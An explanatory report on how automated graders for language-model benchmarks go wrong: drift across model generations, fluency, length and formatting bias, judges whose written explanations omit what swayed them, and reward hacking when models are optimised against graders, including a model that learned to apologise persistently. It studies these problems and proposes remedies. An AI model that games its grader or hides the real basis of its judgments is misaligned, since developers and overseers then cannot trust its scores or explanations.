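The classifier that selects items should not also score them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are real breaches, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the breaches and 90% of the rest. It flags 90 real breaches and 90 harmless texts. If the developer keeps these 180 texts, the same classifier will label them all as breaches, although only half are. A second classifier with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would flag 81 of the real breaches and 9 of the harmless texts, which gives the correct rate of 50%. In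 DeNEVIL, the models write new continuations before the final scoring, so the effect would be smaller, but the search would still favour openings whose continuations the classifier tends to misclassify.

Duan and colleagues did use two classifiers. RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, scored text during the search, and LLaMA-2-7B, which they trained with LoRA, did all the other scoring. But they trained both on the same examples, a mixture of human stories and text from open models and OpenAI models. The two probably share many mistakes, so the separation is only partial. (The paper puts the training set at 14,483 examples, though the three sources it lists add up to 14,883.)

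The researchers also tested both classifiers on 1,000 pairs of texts written by GPT-4, which had supplied none of the training data. One text in each pair complied with a value and the other violated it.

| | RoBERTa-large (search) | LLaMA-2-7B (final scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, validation set | 90.51% | 90.22% |
| F1, validation set | 90.54% | 90.23% |
| Accuracy, GPT-4's texts | 80.30% | 80.60% |
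| F1, GPT-4's texts | 78.57% | 79.20% |

The error rate roughly doubled, although Duan and colleagues describe the result as good generalisation. On a balanced set like this one, Youden's *J* is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.61 for the scoring classifier. A real difference of ten points between two models that write like GPT-4 would therefore appear as about six.

GPT-4 was also one of the models Duan and colleagues compared, and it had more breaches than ChatGPT. They suggest that ChatGPT has tighter restrictions and that GPT-4 writes more elaborate stories, which gives its characters more chances to misbehave. Both explanations are plausible, but the classifier misjudged nearly a fifth of GPT-4's texts, so its errors could also explain some of the gap.

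### The same grader, newer models

In a more systematic study, Singh and colleagues trained graders to pick the correct one of two responses by older models, then tested them on pairs of responses by newer models.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each question from each of nine models. On the mathematics problems, the four "weak" models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were right 17–26% of the time, and the five "strong" ones, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, 42–50%. The researchers built graders from three models, using SFT, DPO or both, and trained each version once on the weak models' responses and once on the strong models' responses. No grader judged responses from the model it was built on.

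The weak and strong test sets used the same questions and had 2,500 pairs each. A grader saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right response both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows the percentage scores for mathematics problems that were not in the training data.

| Grader and recipe | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
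|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
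| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 |

All nine graders trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong responses instead improved the results on strong responses every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 pairs, a drop of less than about three points between two test sets could be due to chance, so the consistent direction across graders is better evidence than most of the individual differences.

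Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B with DPO, and say that larger graders gain more from retraining with DPO. Their results table lists that gain for Ministral 8B with both recipes. With DPO alone, the 8B and 24B Mistral graders gained almost the same amount, 4.3 and 4.4 points.

Old training data may not have caused the drop on strong responses. Before being trained as graders, the three models already did worse on strong responses than on weak ones, by 3.5 points on average, and training on weak responses barely changed this average drop, to 3.6 points. A strong model's wrong answers are probably harder to spot. But training can overcome this, because eight of the nine graders trained on strong responses did better on strong responses than on weak ones. The gain from retraining, 4.1 points on average, is therefore a better estimate than the drop of how much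 old training data hurts a grader.

Retraining did little harm to the grading of older models. On weak responses, the retrained graders scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than graders trained on weak responses. A developer can therefore use a new grader on a leaderboard's old responses without losing much accuracy.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where the results table covers only the Ministral and Mistral graders. The drop on strong responses was 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the gain from retraining was 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. If they are right, the mathematics results are the better guide for reasoning benchmarks.

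### Updating a grader instead of starting again

Training a grader from scratch for every generation of models takes a lot of compute. Training the old grader a little more on new responses takes less. Singh and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems with DPO, giving each old grader one pass through the strong responses, compared with three passes for the graders they trained from scratch.

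The paper reports that updating the old graders removed most of the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three graders, but its results table doesn't support that. On strong responses, the updated graders were still 3.7 to 4.3 points below those trained from scratch. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.3 points over its old version, but Mistral 24B gained only 0.7 and Ministral 8B gained nothing. More passes might have closed the gap, so this is not strong evidence against updating in general.

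The graders lost more accuracy on new questions than on new models. The researchers compared the graders' accuracy on fresh responses to training questions with their accuracy on responses to unseen questions. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%, for the Mistral 24B grader trained with both recipes on strong responses. The untrained models did about as well on both sets of questions, so the unseen ones weren't much harder. The graders may have partly memorised which answers were right.

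A developer who adds items to a benchmark should therefore expect the grader to be less accurate on them than on the items it was trained on. AMAeval's 75% accuracy was measured on held-out scenarios, so it already reflects this drop.

The study is a limited guide to benchmark scores. The graders only compared pairs, so the results don't show whether an old grader would pass too many responses from new models or too few. The labels come from matching final answers, not from judging the reasoning. The strong models were generally newer, so the study can't separate the effects of a new writing style from those of greater ability.

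### When the grader changes or disappears

Benchmark developers don't always choose when their grader changes. GPT-judge, the grader for TruthfulQA, ran only on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model behind it. Anyone can still train a replacement on the public data, but one built on a different model will have its own error rates, so it would have to regrade the old answers to make old and new scores comparable.

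A company that hosts a prompted judge on its servers can also update the model while keeping its name. The same response may then get a different verdict, and the developer may never learn why. Using a dated version reduces this risk for as long as the company offers it.

Grading accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of model. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had three models choose the better of two answers to questions about images. With a plain fixed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 75.4% of the 1,247 comparisons in VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1 on 62.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 47.3%. Claude was also very sensitive to the order of the answers, choosing the same one in only 49% of cases when the researchers swapped them.

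Jwa and colleagues were mainly interested in judges designed to change. In their method, Learning While Evaluating, the judge revises its own instructions without access to correct labels. It keeps a set of general instructions, called a meta-prompt, and uses it to write specific instructions for each comparison. It then gives a verdict and critiques its own work. After every four comparisons, it rewrites the meta-prompt using those critiques.

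Doing this for every comparison cost 10.9 times as much as the plain prompt. In a cheaper version, the judge first grades every comparison twice with the plain prompt, once with the answers in each order, and applies the new method only where the verdicts conflict. This version cost 3.9 times as much as the plain prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 was right in both orders.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench (1,000 comparisons) |
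|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.9% | 74.7% |
| Learning on every comparison | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| Learning on conflicting verdicts only | 64.8% | 80.8% |

The version that revisits only conflicting verdicts can't do worse than the plain prompt on this measure, because the plain prompt gets no credit for those verdicts. But the size of the gain is still informative. On VL-RewardBench, the plain prompt gave conflicting verdicts in 248 cases. The new method settled about 173 of them and got about 148 of those right, which is much better than guessing. However, it can't correct a judge that is wrong in both orders, and Jwa and colleagues found that a weaker open model often failed to write usable instructions.

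On a leaderboard, this can make comparisons unfair because the judge grades the first and last responses under different instructions. If it grades all of model A's responses before model B's, it will have learned from more responses by the time it reaches B's. Jwa and colleagues tried three random orders and found similar overall accuracy in each, but individual verdicts could still have differed between orders. A developer could avoid the problem by letting the judge learn on a separate set of responses, then freezing its instructions before it grades any that count toward the leaderboard.

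### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest protection is to freeze the grader by saving its weights, input template, settings and acceptance threshold, and publishing a version number with every score. Developers can do this with an open model, such as the one behind AMAeval's classifier, but with a company's hosted model they can only record which version they used. A frozen grader's error rates can still change as new models write differently, so the developer will eventually want to retrain it.

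When that happens, the developer needs the old responses as well as the old scores. Suppose a benchmark uses one grader in 2025 and a retrained one in 2026. A 2025 model writes good responses 60% of the time, and a 2026 model 70% of the time. The old grader accepts 90% of the 2025 model's good responses but only 80% of the 2026 model's, whose style is new to it. The new grader accepts 95% of both models' good responses. Both graders wrongly accept 20% of bad responses.

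| | 2025 grader | 2026 grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 62% | 65% |
| 2026 model | 62% | 72.5% |

A leaderboard that published each year's original score would show a rise from 62% to 72.5%, or 10.5 points. Regrading the stored 2025 responses shows that 3 of those points came from the change of grader and 7.5 from the models. The 10.5-point rise is close to the true difference of 10 points only because the new grader's leniency roughly offsets its tendency to shrink differences.

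Running the old grader on the new responses is also worthwhile. In this example it shows no progress, because its lower sensitivity to the new style hides the improvement. The two graders differ by 3 points on the old model and by 10.5 on the new one, so they disagree mainly about the new model's responses. The scores alone can't show which grader is right, so people would have to label a sample of those responses.

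Regrading doesn't help when the items have changed too, because the old model never answered the new ones. If the old model is still available, the developer can run it on the new items. Otherwise, the two editions need some items in common, known as anchor items.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives a way to use them. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) applied it to machine-learning benchmarks, with models as the test-takers. In its fullest common form, the probability that a model gets an item right is

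*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance of a lucky guess. Since ability and difficulty are separate quantities, a developer can estimate how much harder the new items are from models that also answered the anchors.

Suppose the 2025 model scored 70% on the 2025 items and the 2026 model scored 60% on the 2026 items. On the anchors, the 2025 model scored 65% and the 2026 model scored 75%, so the 2026 model is better and the 2026 items must have been harder. If *a* is 1, *c* is 0 and the items within each set are equally difficult, the gap in ability is ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.48. The 2026 model's 60% corresponds to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 on the same scale. Subtracting the gap gives −0.07, so the 2025 model would have scored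 about 48% on the 2026 items.

This takes a fair number of anchors. With 100, the ten-point gap between the models has a margin of error of about 13 points, and with 400 the margin is about 6. Cardoso and colleagues found that half of the 72 datasets in one benchmark were as useful for evaluating models as the full set, so choosing anchors well may reduce the number needed. The anchors must also stay out of training data, or new models will seem to have improved more than they have. If the grader has changed between editions, the developer has to regrade the old model's anchor responses before comparing scores.

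## Why graders reward fluent but faulty reasoning

Fluency bias is a common cause of grading errors. A grader with this bias gives higher grades to polished, long or confident text, whether or not the reasoning is valid, so the benchmark partly measures how well models write. Error rates alone don't reveal the bias, because they only measure how often the grader is wrong.

### Polish as a stand-in for validity

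People who reason carefully often write carefully too, and stronger language models tend to do both better than weaker ones. Polished text and valid reasoning therefore usually occur together in training data. Training rewards anything that brings the grader's scores closer to the labels, and polish is much easier to detect than a bad inference.

Suppose people have labelled 100 test chains:

| | Valid | Invalid |
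|---|---|---|
| Polished | 40 | 15 |
| Rough | 10 | 35 |

Seventy-five of the chains are either polished and valid or rough and invalid. A grader that accepts every polished chain and rejects every rough one is therefore 75% accurate, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. It accepts all 15 polished invalid chains and rejects all 10 rough valid ones. An ordinary mediocre grader could have the same figures without getting every one of those 25 chains wrong.

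If a benchmark uses this grader on a model that always writes polished text, the model scores 100%, whether 60% or 30% of its chains are valid. Correcting the score with the test-set error rates gives (1 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.5 = 140%, which is impossible. AMAeval's classifier produced similar impossible results on the deductive task. Fluency bias may be part of the reason, but it probably isn't all of it, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote both the right and the wrong arguments in the training data, so both should have been about equally polished.

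*RRM* (2024) makes the same point about length. If 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a grader can be 80% accurate just by counting tokens. The paper also proves that ordinary training data can't always show whether a feature like length influences people's preferences or only correlates with them.

This can happen even when the labels have no bias. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates human ratings that depend only on content and random noise. The grader gets a noisy measure of the content and the exact length of the response, and a hidden factor makes good content and long responses go together. An ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, presumably because length carries information about the content that the noisy measure misses. Each unit of padding then raises a response's score by about 0.53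 points.

A different fitting method, which first removes whatever length can predict, reduced the weight on length to about zero. But a grader that ignores length should be slightly less accurate on the original data, where length was informative. A developer who chooses between graders by their accuracy on ordinary test data would therefore tend to choose the biased one.

### An early case in essay scoring

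Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test, had this problem with e-rater, a program it fitted to essays that people had already scored. E-rater measured features such as sentence structure, vocabulary and phrases that signal an argument. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers scored the same essays for comparison.

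The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. We would expect this from a grader that relies on surface features, since adding those features to a bad argument is easier than making a good argument without them. According to the study, e-rater might fail to score essays accurately if it were the only grader on a high-stakes test.

### Grading a solution without the question

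Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or changed parts of the input to trained graders of mathematics and measured how the scores changed. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping it for another question changed them more, and replacing its numbers with random ones often changed them most, especially on easier school problems.

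They also had graders pick the best of several solutions. The table shows the results for eight solutions per problem by Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, averaged over four test sets. Both graders are based on Llama 3.1 8B. Taking one solution from the model, without a grader, gave 24.8%.

| What the grader received | Correct picks, whole-solution grader | Correct picks, step grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
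| Full solution, no question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| A different question and the full solution | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the graders kept between 70% and 80% of their advantage over a single solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that such graders mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it solves the problem. This is reasonable, but solutions often restate much of the problem, so the graders may have been able to infer the question.

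The paper's claim that the question has minimal impact is too strong for this table, where removing the question hurt results about as much as removing half of the solution. The claim better fits the tests with a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the question there lowered one grader's average only from 66.5% to 66.1% with 16 solutions, but the model scored 64.4% without any grader, so the grader had added only 2.1 points. The graders clearly use the question when they have it, since a wrong question made them useless.

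Coherence is still a risky thing to reward. A solution can misremember a fact in its first line and follow from it perfectly.

### Showing the reasoning to a judge

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, April 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can read how a model reached its answer. Four models answered questions from two factual datasets (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH500), with up to 500 questions from each. Ten prompted judges then had to say whether they were certain that an answer was correct. In one condition they received only the answer, and in the other they also received the reasoning.

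The next table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions. Only 23.2% of these answers were correct. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts these into separate shares of the wrong answers and the correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
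|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

When given the reasoning, all seven judges that Tu and colleagues classed as weak accepted more wrong answers, while the three strong judges accepted fewer. The researchers say that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. Claude's agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

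But that rise in agreement is misleading, because when more than three-quarters of the answers are wrong, a judge can agree more often just by becoming stricter. Claude also began to reject 44% of the correct answers, and its Youden's *J*, which measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad ones, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. *J* fell for nine of the ten judges and rose only for DeepSeek, from 0.46 to 0.52.

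Better-written reasoning misled the strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 17% to 87%, and Claude's share rose from 12% to 63%. A judge that isn't misled by a small model's reasoning may still be misled by a stronger model's, and leaderboards usually include both small and strong models.

The weak judges had similar results in mathematics. On a balanced set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to MATH500 problems, Qwen3-14B accepted 34% of the wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 87% with it. GPT-4o did much better, accepting one of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and six with it. On the easier GSM8K, reasoning seemed to improve the weak judges, but 94% of those answers were correct, so being lenient barely lowered their scores.

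Tu and colleagues then altered the reasoning to find out which of its features mattered. They inserted four sentences of general knowledge unrelated to the question, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. When these came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. When they came at the end, the rates fell less, to 39.2% and 86.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate barely changed and stayed above 90%.

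The inserted sentences were fluent and true but broke the coherence of the reasoning, so the test they call a fluency test measures coherence. The answers had not changed, and 44.8% of them were correct, yet DeepSeek accepted only 1.0% after the insertion at the start. It must have rejected nearly all the correct ones.

Making the inserted sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, though not steadily. GPT-4o accepted 13.4% of the answers when one false sentence was at the start, but 23.4% in the version labelled as all false.

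The study is indirect evidence about benchmarks like AMAeval, because its judges had no training for the task, gave a one-word verdict without writing anything first, and assessed the answer rather than the reasoning. A trained classifier might do better. But as the researchers point out, a grader that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to be good at checking every step that leads to it.

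### Length, formatting and settled answers

Length bias also affects trained graders. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in mathematical solutions without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in more words. Process reward models consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

Prompted judges vary more. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five prompted judges 50 pairs of responses. One response in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The length score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The formatting score is the share in which it chose markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) minus the share in which it chose plain prose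 with the same content.

| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, a length score could be off by up to 0.28, so the figures for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no preference. The difference between Llama and Claude is large enough to be real. In a control test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. All five could detect useful extra length, but three also rewarded padding.

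Readers might simply find markdown easier to read. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs, which is a wide gap, although only two people took part.

Graders can also pass a wrong response because it looks finished. In February 2026, Weir and colleagues reported that their plain prompted judge was very likely to pass a reasoning trace that seemed to have settled on an answer, even if the answer was unsound. On software tasks, the judge caught only 12.2% of the incorrect traces.

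Hiding the last quarter of each trace raised this to 46.3%, and raised the share caught from 16.1% to 25.8% in mathematics and from 77.7% to 89.3% in chemical engineering. But the judge also rejected more correct traces, so it got no better at telling them from faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 56.1% to 49.7% on the software tasks, which is no better than guessing, and barely moved in the other two subjects. Telling the judge that the full trace was only an excerpt had almost no effect.

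### Explanations that omit the cause

Two studies suggest that developers often can't find a judge's bias by reading the explanation it writes with its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two responses and give a reason. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of explanations written for Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After the responses in the prompt, they added made-up labels for who had written each one, or when.

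On the ELI5 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the same responses 42% of the time. Gemini's rate fell less, from 58% to 42%. GPT-4o also chose the first response 62% of the time when told that an expert had written it and an unknown source had written the second, but 44% of the time when told the reverse. None of the explanations mentioned the labels; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

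*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Education labels had some of the largest effects. On the stories, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 percentage points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Swapping the dates moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

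There were exceptions on ELI5, where Qwen mentioned education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B did so in 58%. Qwen also mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46% of its ELI5 explanations, although swapping them moved its choices by only three points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs. Gender labels had no consistent effect on any judge. A judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence of what changed its verdict, because it can leave out factors that did and mention others that didn't.

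Most benchmarks don't attach labels like these, but a response can contain similar cues, such as a claim to expertise. A trained classifier that returns only a score gives no explanation to check. In either case, a developer has to change the text to see whether the grade changes.

### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that polish no longer predicts the label. Adding plausible wrong examples does half of this. With the 100 chains above, adding 25 that are polished but invalid would leave 40 valid and 40 invalid polished chains, so polish would no longer be a reason to accept. But 35 of the 45 rough chains would still be invalid, so the grader could learn to reject rough writing even when the reasoning is valid. To prevent this, the developer would also need to add 25 rough but valid chains.

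Lightman and colleagues' practice of labelling convincing wrong solutions supplies only the first kind, and they did not measure its effect on fluency bias.

Paired rewrites supply both polished invalid chains and rough valid ones. For each chain, a person or a model writes a second version with the same reasoning but the opposite level of polish, and both versions keep the same label. The 100 chains become 200, and a grader that uses only polish is right on exactly half of them. The main risk is that a model asked to polish an invalid argument may repair it, or that roughening a valid one may remove a necessary step, so people would have to check at least a sample of the rewrites. Developers can also keep some pairs out of training and use them to test the finished grader.

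Length is easier to control because a program can measure it. The simplest method subtracts a small amount from the grade for each token. Zheng and colleagues compared this with their own method, which trains a second model to estimate how much of a score comes from length and wordy style. They also add λ*ρ*² to the training loss, where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's scores and step length, and λ sets how strongly to discourage that correlation. They tested each version by having it choose from 16 solutions to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems.

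| Model that wrote the solutions | No correction | Length penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 57.9% | 58.2% | 61.5% |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 48.2% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| MuggleMath 13B | 44.8% | 44.7% | 45.9% |

The penalty made the chosen solutions shorter but hardly changed how many were correct. The full method did better, though two of its three gains were only 1.1 points. With Llama 3 70B, it also cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 tokens to 258.

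A length penalty can also do harm. Some chains are longer because they include steps that others skip, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. The penalty would increase the bias of a judge that already prefers shorter responses, as Claude Sonnet 4 may. Soumik compared several ways of prompting judges and combining their verdicts and found none that reduced length bias in every model. Asking judges for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced their preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of it remained.

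Weir and colleagues' lists of specific errors helped the judge less on philosophy and psychology questions than on technical subjects. With the lists, the judge caught 34.3% of the incorrect traces, up from 22.5%, but its balanced accuracy stayed at about 57%. The researchers note that correct labels are hard to obtain in these subjects without experts, so the test may understate the benefit. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that any of these remedies had worked on a benchmark of moral reasoning.

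## What happens when models are optimised against the grader

Fluency bias can distort a score even when nobody is trying to raise it. The errors grow when a developer uses the grader's scores to select or train a model, because this favours responses that the grader overrates. The result is grader gaming, in which the grade rises without a matching rise in quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the developer may believe that the model is improving.

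### Why accuracy on ordinary text is not enough

Suppose a grader is good in general but gives top marks to an odd kind of empty response, which makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs. A test set of 200 responses has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and one or two would hardly change the grader's measured accuracy. But if a developer samples 1,000 responses to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes an empty response, which would get top marks. Training can also favour empty responses. If each round doubles their odds, they make up about half of the model's outputs after ten rounds.

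*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a grader had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The model in training apologised persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed.

A grader therefore has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation leads a model to produce, not only on those people have already labelled, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. The grader with higher validation accuracy can be the worse one to train against. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that graders that reason in writing consistently beat answer-only graders on validation tasks, but that their advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once developers train a model against them.

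### Three kinds of pressure

The mildest optimisation pressure comes from reporting the best of many variants. Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good versions of a model, each of which would score 60% on average. With 500 items, chance alone moves each score by about 2.2 points (one standard deviation), so the best of the 20 will score about 64%. If the grader also overrates some versions and underrates others, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will score about 67%. Using ten times as many items would remove most of the chance variation, but the best version would still score nearly 66%, because the grader would still overrate the same versions.

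Training on the grader's score is a stronger form of optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the model may write text that it would almost never have written before training, and that is unlike anything in the grader's training data.

A developer can also train on a similar grader instead of the benchmark's own. Suppose responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the training grader adds random error of the same size. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its grade will be about 3.5 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above. If the benchmark's grader makes unrelated errors, its grade for that response will be about 1.8 above average, which matches the response's quality. If the two graders' errors have a correlation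 of 0.5, the benchmark's grade will be about 2.7 above average, which is about 0.9 too high.

Graders could easily share that much error. AMAeval's labelled chains are public, and its classifier started from an open Qwen model, so a developer who trained a grader on the same data would probably reproduce many of the classifier's mistakes. Training a model against that grader could raise its AMAeval score by more than its improvement in reasoning would justify, even if the developer never used the official classifier.

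### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised against a grader before the grader becomes unreliable. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" grader, which had 6 billion parameters and, like their other models, came from the GPT-3 family. The gold grader chose the better response in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold grader to check whether the responses had really improved.

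The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n* selection, in which the developer samples *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The distance *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant *α* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *β* sets how soon further optimisation starts to reduce it.

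With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the best-of-*n* formula gives these values:

| Distance *d* | Responses sampled (*n*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 (peak) |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

At *d* = 10, the chosen response is no better than a random one, although the proxy rates it very highly. Nobody could sample enough responses to reach *d* = 10. Gao and colleagues stopped at *n* = 60,000, or a *d* of about 3.2. With a smaller proxy, *β* was larger and the decline came sooner. They chose the formula using only data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

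Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from the original than best-of-*n* can. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, its formula peaks at *d* = 2.7 with a gold score of 1.4 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. Neither the *β* values nor the distances are comparable between the two formulas. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random error in the proxy lowers *α* because some of the optimisation selects responses that scored well by luck. They show that if this error is normally distributed and unrelated to quality, more optimisation never makes the responses worse, so it can't explain the fall in quality. They suggest that quality falls because the proxy relies on patterns, such as a link between length and quality, that stop holding outside its training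 data.

Larger proxies and more training data both improved the results. As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this worked no better than stopping optimisation early. Optimising a 6-billion-parameter model led to about as much gaming as optimising a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

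Their experiment also does not account for errors in the human labels, because it treats the gold grader's scores as correct. On a benchmark like AMAeval, whose annotators often disagreed, optimisation could exploit the annotators' mistakes as well as the classifier's.

### How much a grader's training data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of training data. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the grader learns from *M* comparisons between pairs. The average gain from optimisation can't exceed

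*σ*√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Setting *p* to 1, the most favourable value, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9*σ*, and a million allow 5.4*σ*. A thousand times as many labels therefore raises the ceiling by only 38%. With 1,000 comparisons, the data become the limit at a divergence of 7.6, which best-of-*n* reaches at about 5,400 responses. Searching through more responses than that can't raise the ceiling.

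They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold grader and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, a curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The first two are too close to settle the exact formula, but the returns to extra data clearly diminish.

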